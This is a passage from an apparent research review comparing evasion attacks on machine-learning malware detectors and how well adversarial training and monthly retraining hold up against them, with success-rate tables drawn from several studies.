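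The gradient attack had white-box access and succeeded every time. The feedback-driven attack could get up to about 240 scores per file from the target and succeeded for 13% of files on average. Each test used only malware that the detector and all eight hardened versions of it had caught, which left between 54 and 541 files depending on the month and threshold.

The gradient attack altered the pixels of the image, and there may be no working program that produces the altered image. The feedback-driven attack altered real program files in ways meant to preserve their behavior. The gradient attack's 100% is therefore only an upper limit on its success rate with working programs, and the 87-point gap does not measure how much access to the parameters helps an attacker.

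The 13% success rate is also low for the feedback-driven attack, which succeeded more than 90% of the time when the team checked their copy of it on MalConv. Li and colleagues suggest that the drift-adaptive detector does better because its image network responds to overall patterns and largely ignores small local changes. If so, small changes would also have barely moved the detector's scores, leaving the search with little feedback to guide it.

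### Whether robustness carries over

Li and colleagues then hardened the detector by adversarial training on examples from one attack or the other. They trained some versions only on altered forms of recent malware, and others on altered forms of both older and recent malware. The table shows four of the nine detectors, with the gradient attack at the larger of the two limits tested.

| Training | Success of gradient attack on images | Success of score-guided attack on files | Malware caught before any attack |
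|---|---|---|---|
| No hardening | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
| Gradient examples, older and recent malware | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% |
| Altered files, recent malware only | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |
| Altered files, older and recent malware | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% |

Hardening against one attack did not protect against the other. Hardening on altered files gave no protection against the gradient attack. Across all six versions hardened on gradient examples, the score-guided attack succeeded for 10.2% to 15.0% of files, about as often as without hardening.

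Even a stronger form of the same attack could undo the benefit of training. A classifier trained on small gradient changes missed 3.2% of attacks that used small changes but 75.9% of those that used larger ones.

For an operator, the more worrying result is that training on gradient examples did not reliably protect against real altered files, and it reduced ordinary detection by about 13 points in the version shown. Weakness to the gradient attack is less worrying because it matters only if an attacker can build programs that match the altered images.

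Earlier studies found similar limits. In *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* (2018), each hardened model resisted the attack it had trained on, but all except one did poorly against at least one other. *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (2022) reports that training Android detectors on altered feature lists did not make them highly robust to altered apps. Training on altered apps only sometimes helped against another attack on the same part of the app.

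Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *How to Train your Antivirus*, argue that hardening biases a model towards the changes used in training and can weaken it against others. They recommend training on the full range of changes that attackers can make to real programs, and possibly on nothing else. They tried this on a type of model that comes from a commercial antivirus product and analyses reports of what a program did in a sandbox. After several rounds of attack and retraining, the attack success rate fell from about 100% to about zero. They claim this robustness only for the set of changes they had defined.

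McFadden and colleagues found that hardening a detector against one attack could also make it more robust to another, when both attacks chose from the same changes. They hardened all seven Android detectors in 15 rounds, using either their own policy or the attack by Pierazzi and colleagues. Both attackers then had full access to the hardened detectors, including scores and unlimited queries.

| Hardened on examples from | Success of the learned policy | Success of the attack by Pierazzi and colleagues |
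|---|---|---|
| The learned policy | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| The attack by Pierazzi and colleagues | 62.4% | 35.6% |

Training on the policy's examples gave better average protection against both attacks, including the one not used in training. McFadden and colleagues attribute this to the examples' variety. A policy tries many combinations of changes while it is learning, whereas the attack by Pierazzi and colleagues always makes the change that looks best, so it keeps returning to the same few. Even after the original DREBIN classifier was trained on that attack's examples, the attack still succeeded every time.

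One neural network was a clear exception to the averages. After hardening on the policy's examples, it still accepted 51.2% of the apps altered by the other attack.

Hardening on the policy's examples also lowered the detectors' average F1 score in the first month of testing, from 80.4 to 74.8 out of 100. Over three years, the hardened detectors scored slightly higher than the originals, at 29.5 against 26.7, but both scores were very low because the malware had changed so much.

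*Phantomware* (Rullo, 2026) provides some independent support for the importance of variety. Rullo retrained MalConv on examples from 11 gradient and query techniques. In one malware family, the original detector caught only one of ten new files. Retraining on six examples from one gradient technique raised this to ten, while 49 examples from one query technique raised it only to four. Another query technique also raised it to ten, and another gradient technique raised it to four, so the kind of access did not determine how useful the examples were. However, ten files are a small test, and Rullo examined only two families in this detail.

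### When the attacker or the detector changes

In the hardening tests by McFadden and colleagues, the defender had trained on every change the attacker could make, which a real defender cannot count on. The team therefore repeated the hardening with half of the changes and gradually gave the attacker the rest.

When both sides had the same half of the set, the learned policy succeeded on 8.7% of apps against detectors hardened with its own examples. That rose to 91.3% once the attacker had the full set. Against detectors hardened on the attack by Pierazzi and colleagues, the policy's success rate rose from 49.5% to 96.1%. The detectors trained on the policy's more varied examples did better at every stage, but by the end their lead was only about five points and neither group stopped many attacks.

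Hardening works much better against an attacker who does not adapt to the hardened model. Rullo retrained MalConv on synthetic examples and tested the retrained versions on 1,961 altered files, all prepared on the original model. They caught 96% of the files. Because these stored examples were prepared before the retraining, the test does not show how well an attacker could do with new ones. The retrained versions also wrongly flagged between 1% and 8% of benign files, compared with less than 1% before, and a detector that flags more files overall will also catch more altered ones.

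In their last test, McFadden and colleagues combined hardening with regular updates. Over three years, they retrained some detectors each month on 400 newly labelled apps. The attacker used a label-only policy trained at the start and never changed it.

| Detector | F1 score over three years | Success of the fixed policy |
|---|---|---|
| Original, never updated | 26.7 | 93.9% |
| Updated monthly | 49.8 | 88.5% |
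| Hardened once, never updated | 29.5 | 0.4% |
| Hardened once, then updated monthly | 47.9 | 20.6% |
| Hardened and updated monthly, with new altered examples each time | 49.0 | 0.8% |

Ordinary updates helped the detectors keep up with changes in malware but did little to stop the attack, and they gradually removed some of the protection from earlier hardening. Adding new altered examples to each update kept the detectors current and preserved that protection, but it required running the attack and retraining every month.

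The success rates below 1% depend on the attacker not updating its policy. Against detectors hardened once, a fixed policy with white-box access succeeded 0.1% of the time, while the white-box attack in the earlier hardening test succeeded 9.9% of the time. The team did not test the monthly updates against an attacker who retrained as often as the defender.
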